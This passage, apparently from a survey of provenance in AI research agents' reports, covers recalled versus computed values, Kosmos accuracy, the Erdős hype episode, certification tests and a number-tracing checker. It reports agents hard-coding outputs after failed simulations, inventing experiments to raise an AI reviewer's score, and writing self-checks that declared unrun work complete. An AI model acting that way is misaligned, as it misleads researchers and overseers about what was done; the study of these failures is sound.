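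This check can count against a claim that a value was computed, but it cannot confirm the claim. A reported value of 5.466 Å is plausible, but it appears in published tables, so a model could have recalled it. The check also needs a tight tolerance. The LDA and PBE values differ by only 1.2%, so a test that accepts anything within 5% could not distinguish them from each other or from experiment.

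Even the "experimental" value of 5.416 Å is partly calculated. Csonka and colleagues corrected a room-temperature measurement for temperature, then subtracted 0.014 Å for the remaining vibration, using a formula with one theoretical input. An earlier paper, *Restoring the density-gradient expansion for exchange in solids and surfaces* (2007), had used only half the correct vibration correction for silicon, as its erratum explains. That would have made the value about 5.423 Å. Two agents could retrieve different "experimental" values from the same paper, depending on whether they read the erratum. A retrieved value needs to be reported with the version of its source and the conditions to which it applies.

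### Accuracy by origin in Kosmos

Edison Scientific's agent Kosmos analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours, then writes reports. Each statement in a report cites either a notebook containing the agent's code or a publication. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to classify 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The statements fell into three groups, roughly corresponding to computed, retrieved and inferred material.

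| Basis of the statement | Share accurate | Counts implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The synthesis statements did clearly worse, which fits the definition of an inferred statement, since it can fail through any of its inputs or through the reasoning. But there were only 19 of them, so a standard 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%, and even that treats them as independent although they come from only three reports. There was no group for recalled material, so a statement that Kosmos wrote from memory and attached a source to would have been counted in another group.

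The raters reran the analysis in their own way or searched the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The study therefore measured whether the statements were true, not whether the citations supported them. A true statement would count as accurate even if its citation was irrelevant, and a statement that correctly reported the output of a faulty notebook would count as refuted. However, raters who cannot see the agent's code are less likely to repeat its mistakes, so their agreement with a statement is better evidence that it is true.

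Mitchener and colleagues also report three runs that reproduced human findings without access to the manuscripts. In one, Kosmos analysed unpublished measurements from the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched the human analysis almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The study was not yet public, so Kosmos could not have recalled the result. Both analyses used the same data, so their agreement supports the analysis but would not reveal an error in the measurements. Another run reproduced a finding that was already public. Kosmos could not retrieve that paper during the run, but the model might have known the result from its training.

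A computed value can also be correct while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology by comparing the proposed genes with random ones. One hypothesis was that the activity of certain DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation through the gene p53. The correlation was −0.40 across the four cell lines with complete data, but 75.6% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis.

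A claim about another gene, CDO1, was well supported, since only 0.39% of random genes matched its correlation of 0.70. The evaluators judged a third result, a set of 12 genes meant to predict whether prostate cancer returns, plausible but uncertain. They suspect that Kosmos made the p53 link look convincing by drawing on known biology, although the computed result was weak.

### Telling an agent to ignore what it knows

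Lee and Rondinelli (2026) built an agent that labels the origin of its choices. Their paper, *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, deals with molecules in which several arrangements of the electrons matter at once. Before a calculation on such a molecule, someone has to choose an active space, the set of electrons and orbitals to treat in full detail. This choice usually takes expert judgement.

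To choose an active space, the agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, searches a database of published calculations for a similar molecule. If it finds one, it must cite the entry. Otherwise it chooses from general principles and tags the record to show this. The tag stays with the data on export, so later users can separate literature-based choices from the agent's own.

Lee and Rondinelli tested the agent on 84 molecules with 558 reference values from QUESTDB, a collection of the energies molecules absorb when their electrons are excited. Coverage is the share of these values for which the agent's result could be matched unambiguously to the right transition.

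| What the agent received | Coverage | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Software manual and literature database | 24.9% | 0.373 eV |
| The same, plus expert rules for diagnosing failed calculations | 44.1% | 0.339 eV |
| Everything needed to repeat the published QUESTDB calculations | 67.7% | 0.023 eV |

The expert rules mainly helped the agent complete more calculations. On the 109 transitions it identified both with and without the rules, its error was slightly larger with them (0.268 eV) than without them (0.242 eV).

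The agent found a suitable precedent for all but four molecules, so nearly every choice has the same tag. The split is too uneven to show which origin leads to better results. The tags also depend on the agent's own account of where each choice came from, and it could recall an active space from memory and then find a database entry that fits. The paper has only a placeholder where the link to the promised data and reasoning logs should be, so outsiders cannot yet check for this.

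Since the reference values were public, the model might have seen them in training. Lee and Rondinelli told the agent to exclude anything it knew from QUESTDB. They describe their design as a partial control and do not test whether the instruction worked. An instruction alone probably wouldn't work, because a model can refrain from citing a paper but cannot remove the paper's influence on its next choice. The log doesn't show that influence.

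The agent's errors were about 15 times as large under the instruction as when it had the full QUESTDB protocols, so it was probably not copying the reference energies. This evidence is indirect, and the agent could still have remembered suitable active spaces.

One rule for finishing a calculation requires the agent to investigate any strong disagreement with the literature, and another lists consistency with the literature among the conditions for success. Agreement with the literature is therefore partly a result of these rules, although database entries supply methods and active spaces, which limits the effect on the energies.

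Study design can exclude recall more reliably than an instruction not to rely on it. The strongest option is to use results that did not exist when the model was trained, as in the Kosmos run on unpublished data. Another is to use realistic data that conflict with established expectations, as *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, does in some cases. If an agent still reports the textbook answer, it did not get that answer from the data.

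### Evidence codes and separate columns

Databases run by people have labelled origins for decades. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. Each annotation that links a gene to a function carries a reference and an evidence code:

| Code | Meaning | Basis of the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Inferred from direct assay | An experiment tested the function directly |
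| ISS | Inferred from sequence or structural similarity | The gene resembles another gene with a known function |
| TAS | Traceable author statement | A publication states the function and cites the original evidence |
| NAS | Non-traceable author statement | A publication states the function without evidence that a reader can trace |
| IC | Inferred by curator | A curator derived the function from another annotation and recorded which one |
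| IEA | Inferred from electronic annotation | Software assigned the function, and no curator reviewed the individual case |

Three of these codes would be useful in agents' reports. TAS marks a claim from a paper that contains the evidence trail, and NAS marks one from a paper that merely repeats the claim. An agent that retrieves a number from the introduction of a review should say so. With IC, the curator must name the annotation behind the inference, and an agent's inferred statements need the same link to their inputs.

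The Gene Ontology Consortium warns that its evidence codes describe the type of evidence and do not rank its quality. A very strong similarity argument can be better evidence than a badly done assay. The four origins do not rank quality either, since a computed value from a faulty script is worse than a retrieved value from a careful measurement.

The codes have no category for recalled values, because curators must give a reference for each annotation. A reporting format for agents needs one, because if the only options are "computed" and "retrieved", an agent has to mislabel a recalled number or leave it out.

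PubChem, the chemical database of the US National Institutes of Health, lists a compound's computed and experimental properties under separate headings. The computed entries include the name and version of the program used. An agent that looks up either kind is reporting a retrieved value, so its report should also state whether the source measured or calculated it.

A computed value can depend on experimental ones even when they appear under separate headings. For example, PubChem uses XLogP3 to estimate how a compound divides between an oily liquid and water. The program can start from the measured value of a similar compound and adjust for differences in structure. For a well-studied drug, close agreement between the computed and experimental entries may partly reflect measurements the program used.

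### Calculations that contain published numbers

Almost every calculation uses some published numbers, such as the mass of an electron. These are fine to use if they carry no information about the quantity that the report later compares with experiment. If one does, the report has to name it next to the result.

In tests by Csonka and colleagues, for example, the density functionals PBE and LDA had average errors of 9% and 15% for the bulk modulus, which describes how strongly a solid resists compression. Both errors can fall to about 5% if the calculation uses the measured lattice constant. This is legitimate, but the result is then a computed value with a retrieved input, and the lower error does not show that PBE itself has become more accurate. A label such as "computed with PBE, using the measured lattice constant" makes this clear.

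A fitted parameter creates a stronger dependence. Csonka and colleagues mention earlier work that obtained the lattice constant of aluminium by averaging the results of two types of functional with chosen weights. For silicon, a weighted average of 20.6% of the PBE value and 79.4% of the LDA value gives 5.416 Å, exactly the corrected experimental value. If a script calculated this number, a provenance record would correctly list it as computed. But the agreement is no evidence of the method's accuracy, because the weights were chosen to match the experimental value.

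The weights are informative when applied to a material that was not used to fit them. For germanium, they give 5.651 Å, 0.2% above the corrected experimental value of 5.640 Å. This is a real test, but a limited one, because germanium is chemically similar to silicon. A report that uses fitted parameters should therefore list the data used to fit them and keep those data separate from the test data.

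Predictions from machine-learning models need the same care, because the models' parameters are fitted to large collections of data. The agent of Pires and colleagues used such a model to estimate a band gap of 1.63 eV for a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus. The researchers later ran the more accurate method that the model approximates and got 1.50 eV, within the error they expected. The comparison is fair because the prediction came first and the database had no value from that method.

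### Citations added afterwards

Suppose an agent recalls that silicon's lattice constant is 5.431 Å, writes this down, and then searches for a page that contains the number. It finds the NIST table and cites it. The citation is correct because the table supports the claim, but it is not faithful because the agent took the number from memory.

Searching for a source that matches a number the agent already has biases the search, even for a well-known constant. An agent that looks for a page giving silicon's lattice parameter as 5.431 Å will tend to find one, even if better sources give another value or the number applies under different conditions. NIST gives its value for an ideal crystal in a vacuum at 22.5 °C. An agent that only checks whether the digits match can easily miss this and compare the number with a calculation for absolute zero.

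A value's label can change from "recalled" to "retrieved" if the agent opens the source, takes the value and its conditions from there, and corrects its text where it differs from the source. If the agent only confirms the digits, a label such as "recalled, then checked against NIST" is accurate. The order of events in the trajectory shows which happened. If a number appears in the draft before the agent has opened any source for it, the number did not come from the source cited later.

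Recalled arguments are harder to identify than recalled values. In 2025 GPT-5 gave a group of researchers a short, correct proof about error-correcting codes. They believed part of the result was new until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new session, it named Alon's paper. Citing the paper at that point properly credits Alon, but it cannot show whether GPT-5 reconstructed the argument in the first session or reproduced it from training.

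Referees face the same uncertainty. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians reviewed proofs written by AI systems. All three reviewers of one submission asked for revisions because it did not cite similar arguments in the literature. One wrote that the omission would be very concerning if the system had known the earlier work, but the reviewer had no way to find out. A report has to cite the earlier work either way, just as human authors have to cite relevant earlier work that they discover only after finishing their own.

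### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counted 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports. Weil deleted the post.

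The word "found" was ambiguous, since one can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, blamed the model for presenting other people's answers as its own. Bloom's account instead points to the announcement, since GPT-5 had supplied references and people then described the retrieved results as new. Sellke and another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, had prompted the model to look for forgotten solutions. This was useful work, and the label "retrieved" would have described it accurately.

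Calling a problem "open" also needed a source. On Bloom's site, the label meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. A claim that a result is new depends on a search, even when the proof is formal, so a report should give the date and extent of that search. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) does this well. It describes a formal proof by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, and explains that a forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions had looked for one without success. It claims only that nobody had found prior literature by the time of writing.

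A community wiki now labels AI contributions to these problems. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), it has separate categories for standalone AI results, results for which someone later found comparable literature, results that built on known literature from the start, and literature searches. The labels can change when earlier work turns up. The survey also describes a screening of 700 supposedly open conjectures in which experts judged that AI had addressed 13. AI had found existing solutions to eight of these, and its results on the other five seemed to be new.

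Adamczewski (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, notes that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution was already in the literature and hence in the training data. His benchmark therefore uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model cannot memorise a complete solution that nobody has published, so this greatly reduces the risk of recall, though a published solution could have been overlooked. A model may also recall most of the steps and add only the last one, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than "solved" suggests.

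### Testing whether the experiments were needed

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose an experimental test of where a result came from. Their Discovery Certification Protocol asks whether other agents could have reached the same score without the experiments. It applies to results that a program can score, and has three stages, called gates:

1. Gate 1 checks on hidden data that the result is a useful improvement over a baseline.
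2. Gate 2 gives the task to fresh agents with the same model, starting information and budget. They also receive every web page that the original agent saw, but no record of its run and no new measurements. They may use any valid method. If one of them comes close enough to the original score, the claim that the experiments were needed fails.
3. Gate 3, which is optional, starts pairs of agents from the same point. One agent in each pair receives true feedback from its experiments and the other receives neutral messages.

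Gate 2 deals with recall more directly than an instruction to ignore prior knowledge would. The fresh agents may use anything they remember, and the test measures how far they can get with memory, the web pages and reasoning.

In one trial, agents had to work out how four on/off choices affect the accuracy of a program that predicts the resistance of yacht hulls. Of the 16 combinations, the original agent knew the results for two, measured eight more and predicted the remaining six. Its completed table scored 0.7677 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of 96 fresh agents reached the required 0.7177, and the best scored 0.4641. In a second trial, on radar data, all 96 attempts also failed.

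If n independent attempts all fail, the upper limit for the true success rate at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 4.68% for n = 96. A fresh agent with a 1% chance of reaching the score would still fail all 96 attempts 38% of the time.

The original agent's table contained ten measured entries out of 16, while the fresh agents' tables contained only two. This difference was built into the task and makes the result less surprising. The trial shows that the model could not recall or guess the missing measurements, but it does not show that the original agent used them cleverly. In a separate puzzle about packing items under several limits, a fresh agent found two valid ways to reach the target, so the test can also reject a claim.

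Gate 3 was inconclusive in both trials with real data. With true feedback, 9 of 30 agents reached the target on the yacht task and 16 of 30 on the radar task, compared with none under neutral messages. The protocol requires the lower end of a 99% interval for the difference to be at least 0.30, but it was −0.078 for the yacht task and 0.094 for the radar task. Ning and colleagues issued no formal certificate, which would require an independent authority to approve the test in advance and sign off on the records.

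The protocol also leaves a separate assessment to determine who was first. It could still expose some mistakes like the one of October 2025, because the fresh agents receive the web pages that the original agent read and should succeed quickly if a page contains the solution. The test would miss a solution in a paper that no agent has opened or remembers.

Ning and colleagues spent 54.27 US dollars on 419 sessions for one of their simulated tasks, so the full protocol is affordable for a main result but not for every number in a report. A simpler check for a single value is to ask the same model for it several times without tools or web access. If the model answers 5.466 Å for silicon with PBE, the number in the report could have come from memory, and only the output file can show that the agent calculated it.

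## Invented, misattributed and unverified numbers

A number in an agent's report can fail a check because the agent made it up, because nobody can confirm it, or because it is a real number attached to the wrong result. Each case calls for a different remedy, but people often call all of them "fabrication". *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) reports that coding agents tested on an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, produced "fabricated or unverified" experimental results in roughly 80% of cases. That figure combines made-up numbers with numbers nobody could confirm, and a misattributed number can look like either.

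| Case | What happened | What the records contain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | No run produced the number and no source contains it | Nothing, or a file that a script filled without doing the calculation | Delete the number or run the experiment |
| Misattribution | The agent reported a real number for the wrong experiment, metric, run or source | The number, under a label that doesn't fit the sentence | Correct the number or the sentence |
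| Unverified number | Nobody has found the source yet | No matching entry, or several that might be the right one | Search further, or redo the calculation and save it |

An unverified number may turn out to be correct, misattributed or invented, and the distinctions can be small. An agent fabricated the 596 picojoules it reported for its pruned network, but if it had labelled the number as an estimate, readers could have judged it as an inferred statement.

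### Nine agents and fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on writing follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed extensions of their own work that they believed were unpublished. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to deliver a new paper with code and logs. It had internet access and no time limit. When it stopped, the surrounding program restarted it up to five times to review and improve its work.

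The task description stated the rules in advance, including that numbers in the paper must trace to a log entry. A judge model, GPT-6-Astra, then graded each paper against a list of criteria. The integrity criteria included whether the numbers matched the logs and whether the described method matched the code. Other criteria covered completeness and the scientist's own conditions for success. The judge graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as passed if at least three gradings passed it.

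Of the 135 papers, 21 passed every integrity criterion. GPT-6-Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6-Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the other six agents' papers passed, and no paper met all the conditions.

The integrity gate is strict because a paper fails if it misses a single criterion. Each paper had about 18 integrity criteria, so if an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, only about 40% of its papers would pass. When Lee and colleagues required papers to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 passed, but the same six agents still had none. So the strictness explains some of the better agents' failures, but not those of the other six.

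The 114 failed papers had these problems, and many had more than one:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Results for the existing method are misreported | 15 |
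| Hard-coded results appear as computed ones | 2 |

An agent can claim work it never did without inventing any data. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all runs had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories and found overly lenient self-checks of this general kind in 58.

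To reveal such a gap, a report has to compare the completed runs with the plan the agent wrote beforehand. Readers of these papers could rarely do this themselves, because required files or records, such as a dated plan or the training logs for each random seed, were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

### Small mismatches and little overt cheating

*Beyond fabrication* re-analyses all 540 gradings from this benchmark, criterion by criterion. Of 2,376 integrity criteria, 469 failed. Criteria that compare the paper with the work behind it failed most often. Checks that the paper matched the code failed in 52% of cases, checks that its numbers could be traced failed in 38%, and checks of its claims about what the agent had run failed in 26%. Criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as hard-coded values or the use of outside code, failed in about 1%.

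Typical failures were small. One agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when it had run nine. A third described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. An agent would make errors like these if it described its plan instead of what it ran. A report should therefore take an experiment's settings, like its results, from the logs.

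Run length did not predict whether a paper failed the gate once the analysis accounted for which agent wrote it and which task it had. Papers that failed did come from longer runs, with a median of 9.2 hours against 2.3 hours for those that passed, but the weaker agents tended to run longer.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

The judge's verdicts don't show whether an unsupported number was invented or misplaced. To find out, two members of the *Beyond fabrication* team labelled individual numbers from 18 submissions. For each number, they saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and could search other files.

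| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result entry gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The number is in the files, but only as the result of something else, such as another run or metric | 47 |
| Not found | No entry in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |
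| Total | | 256 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files but as values for something else. The team had deliberately sampled many numbers that its automatic checker had certified, so it weighted each label by how many numbers it represented. For example, if a paper had 100 uncertified numbers and the annotators labelled ten, each of the ten would count ten times. Weighting reduced the 89% share to 81%.

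The wrong-source numbers followed a few recurring patterns:

| Pattern | What the agent reported | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline, the existing method used for comparison |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean relative error over three seeds | The value for one seed, or the absolute error |
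| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control experiment | An error of 0.1437 from a different arm of the study |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for the number of quantum operations | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in a configuration file |

After the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules, the two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined. The first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five labels, all to "wrong source". The count of 47 may therefore be slightly low.

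Of the six numbers that the annotators could not find, some came from earlier publications, others looked like quantities that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved, and a few had no candidate source. *Beyond fabrication* classifies none of them as fabricated, because no one can tell from the files alone whether a number was invented or just not saved.

The same problem affects the 47 wrong-source numbers. Agents' files contain so many values that almost any short number matches something. When the team altered the numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry somewhere, so an invented number would usually be labelled "wrong source". A fidelity of 0.9992 that appears in the baseline's results is probably a mix-up, but a multiplier of 1.57 that appears only as a time in seconds may be a coincidence. The annotators traced only a few numbers to unrelated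 lines, so misattribution is probably the main fault in these papers. But although 81% of the unsupported numbers also occur elsewhere in the files, the share that agents copied from there could be lower. The trajectories could settle some of these cases by showing what the agent had open when it wrote the number.

Citing only a file name would not have prevented most of these errors, because one file can hold the mean, the standard deviation and the baseline. A provenance annotation has to identify the exact entry, and the sentence reporting the number has to give the metric, the statistic and the condition. Building the report from labelled result files, instead of having the model retype the numbers, would prevent many of the errors. Quantities calculated during writing need a short script and a saved output, or readers cannot find them.

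### How the checker works

*Beyond fabrication* describes a checker that tests whether each number in a paper belongs to the result the paper reports it for. The checker uses fixed rules and no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same input.

1. **Collect the claims.** The program extracts numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent from the paper, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It stores the words around each number. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
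2. **Collect the evidence.** It indexes every number in the result files and logs, together with the words in its label and file path. It leaves out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. **Match the value.** An entry u matches a claim v with d decimal places if u rounds to v, that is, if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d). For percentages, the program also tries 100u, so that 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
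4. **Score the context.** For each matching entry, it compares the set C of words around the claim with the set E of words attached to the entry:

   s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The program gives each match between a claim and an entry a score s, which is a fraction. The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator lowers the score for long, generic descriptions that overlap with everything. The claim's score S is its highest s. Bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, do not count. The program then creates ten decoys by shifting the claim's value by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of its last decimal place in both directions. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. Each decoy keeps the same surrounding words and gets its own score, and p = (1 + the number of decoys that score at least S) / 11. A claim is *certified* if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1, which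 requires it to beat all ten decoys. It is *unattributed* if an entry matches its value but the claim fails either test, and *untraced* if no entry matches its value.

Suppose a claim has eight context words and an entry has five. If they share three words, their union contains ten, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √8) ≈ 0.34. If they share only one, the union contains twelve and the score is about 0.10, just below the threshold.

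In one example from the benchmark, an agent wrote that the "half-chain entropy" of a quantum system rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched the value, and the better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the claim. In another example, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that reads raw sensor data. The value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a training setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker left the claim unattributed. The annotators agreed with the checker in both cases, labelling 0.8749 "traceable" and 0.1000 "wrong source".

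The context score and the decoy test guard against different faults. With simple value matching alone, 77% of accepted numbers were actually traceable, and adding the context score raised this share to 92%. The decoy test did not raise it further, but it reduced the acceptance of deliberately wrong values from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoy test would therefore matter most if an agent invented a number close to a real one.

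The labels in the files also matter. Replacing word overlap with a measure of similar meaning made the checker worse. A single token such as "std" separates a standard deviation from a mean, and a measure of general similarity can miss it. Agents that save results under clear labels make this kind of check much easier.

### The checker and a language model compared

The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of these were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). On papers that the team had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. The tradeoff is low coverage, since the checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper.

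The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the paper context and the three best-matching entries, and asked it for a label. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value occurs anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
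| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

Searching the files for the value is nearly useless, because it accepted all but two of the numbers. The language model looks much better than the checker at the same precision, but it is weakest on misattribution, accepting 19 of the 47 wrong-source numbers. It probably accepts a number when a plausible entry has the right digits, as a hurried human reader might. The checker accepted only seven of the 53 unsupported numbers of either kind.

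The checker can sensibly certify the numbers it is able to, with the language model sorting the rest for human review. When the model labeled an uncertified number traceable, it was right 80% of the time, which is accurate enough for setting review priorities but not for making the final decision.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker left 126 of the labelled results uncertified, but the annotators found that 80 of them were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong in most cases.

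The team examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. For 13 of them, the checker found the correct entry but scored it just too low to certify, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and many of its words didn't match the entry. In another 18 cases, a different entry scored higher, often a line in a log. The last six came from dense grids of similar results, where neighbouring values matched equally well.

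The checker finished on 99 papers with 14,577 eligible numbers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. These percentages are lower limits on the share of numbers that are traceable. The checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6-Sol and for the other agents combined, so it did not seem to favour either group's way of storing results. The gap between the agents is therefore probably real, although some of the largest submissions are missing from the comparison.

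Claude Opus 5.5 is an outlier because its checked papers passed 93% of the judge's integrity criteria on average, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers could be traced, so it looked mainly at headline results. *Beyond fabrication* hypothesizes that the agent reported those correctly while many of its other numbers were harder to trace. A check of headline results gives little assurance about secondary numbers, such as the error under one condition.

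Reports should list the three verdicts separately, as in "82 numbers certified, 30 not yet traced to a source, 3 with no match in the files", so that readers know where to look. If a report gives only "71% verified", readers may conclude that the other 29% are wrong.

### A different judge passed twice as many papers

The benchmark's judge was the same model as one of the two highest-scoring agents and came from the same company as the other. *Beyond fabrication* therefore regraded 30 papers with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and criteria. The original judge had passed six of these papers on integrity. Claude passed 12, including seven that the original judge had failed, and failed one that it had passed.

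| Developer of the agent | Papers | Criteria failed, GPT-6-Astra judge | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's agents led only because an OpenAI model graded them. The Claude judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, as expected if it favoured its own developer, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the models may not be the only cause of differences in their grading.

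Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues had both judges grade each paper in another set of 52 four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 45 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 36. In the 30-paper comparison, the Claude judge graded 26 papers only once. But chance alone would not easily explain why seven of the eight changed verdicts went in the same direction.

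Nobody has established which judge is more accurate. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to assess some of the papers, and the original judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its goal. But the scientists were not asked to compare numbers with logs, so this agreement does not validate the integrity verdicts. A pass rate such as 21 of 135 papers depends on the judge as well as the papers, so a report that cites one should name the judge model and its software, and state how many times the judge graded each paper and how the results were combined.

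### Hard-coded results after failed runs

Agents sometimes fabricate results outright. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers by writing the code from scratch. The agents used models from early 2026. The best agent scored 34% overall, and none reproduced a whole task correctly.

In several tasks, the agents invented data in the same way. They wrote plausible simulation code, which crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. They then filled the required output files with hard-coded values, simplified formulas or fitted curves, without finding the cause of the failure. The instructions had explicitly forbidden hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from early instructions over a long run, but they don't report how often this happened.

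One task used a method that calculates the state of a chain of quantum particles by sweeping back and forth along the chain, improving the solution each time. The agent's code had all the expected parts, but its sweeping stage just repeated the warm-up. The figure scripts plotted exponential curves with hard-coded decay constants instead of using the simulation's results. The files had the right format, but some values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

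The judge in *Into the Unknown* found hard-coded results in only two of 135 papers. Most of the agents in that study were newer than those given the physics tasks. The physics tasks also had time limits of between 13 minutes and six hours and required particular files, while agents on the open problems had no time limit and could drop a difficult experiment and write about the rest. Any of these differences might make agents less likely to fill a file with invented values, but nobody has tested them separately.

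The context checker would probably certify a number that an agent invented in this way, because the value is in a result file under the right label and the paper quotes it correctly. To notice the problem, a reader has to check whether the script that wrote the file reads the simulation's output. A provenance annotation should therefore name that script and its inputs. If a simulation fails, the report should say so and label any curve that replaces its output as a fit or an assumption.

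### Experiments that never ran

An agent can also describe an experiment it never ran, without changing any files. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper. When they compared three of its papers with the underlying code and results, they found that two described additional experiments the system had never run, although its instructions forbade this. The main results contained no invented experiments, but the supporting analyses did, and even a careful reviewer may not check those.

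Feedback from an AI reviewer made the problem worse during development. When the reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies, which test a method by removing or changing its parts, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The reviewer read only the paper, so it could not tell that the studies did not exist. Miyai and colleagues found that the highest-scoring versions of one paper contained more invented numbers and claims than the version they chose.

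They added an explicit instruction not to invent data when a reviewer asks for a new experiment, and gave the writing agent a structured summary of each setting and its outcome. The summary was particularly important because the agent still tended to invent results when it lacked enough correct information about the experiments. Together, the two measures reduced the problem, but some invented experiments still reached the final papers.

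Every experiment that a report mentions needs a link to its run, even if the report gives no numbers for it. The context checker looks only at numbers, so it would miss a sentence such as "we also confirmed that the method is robust to noise". Agents should also be able to tell a reviewer that they did not run a requested experiment. A review process that rewards only added experiments encourages agents to make them up.

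Miyai and colleagues also found false improvements that came from genuine calculations. Their agent was supposed to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and it adjusted each image's score using the other images in the same batch. But every batch contained only one kind of image, so the adjustment leaked information about the answer. Finding the fault required knowing how researchers in the field normally set up this test.

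### How often accusations are wrong

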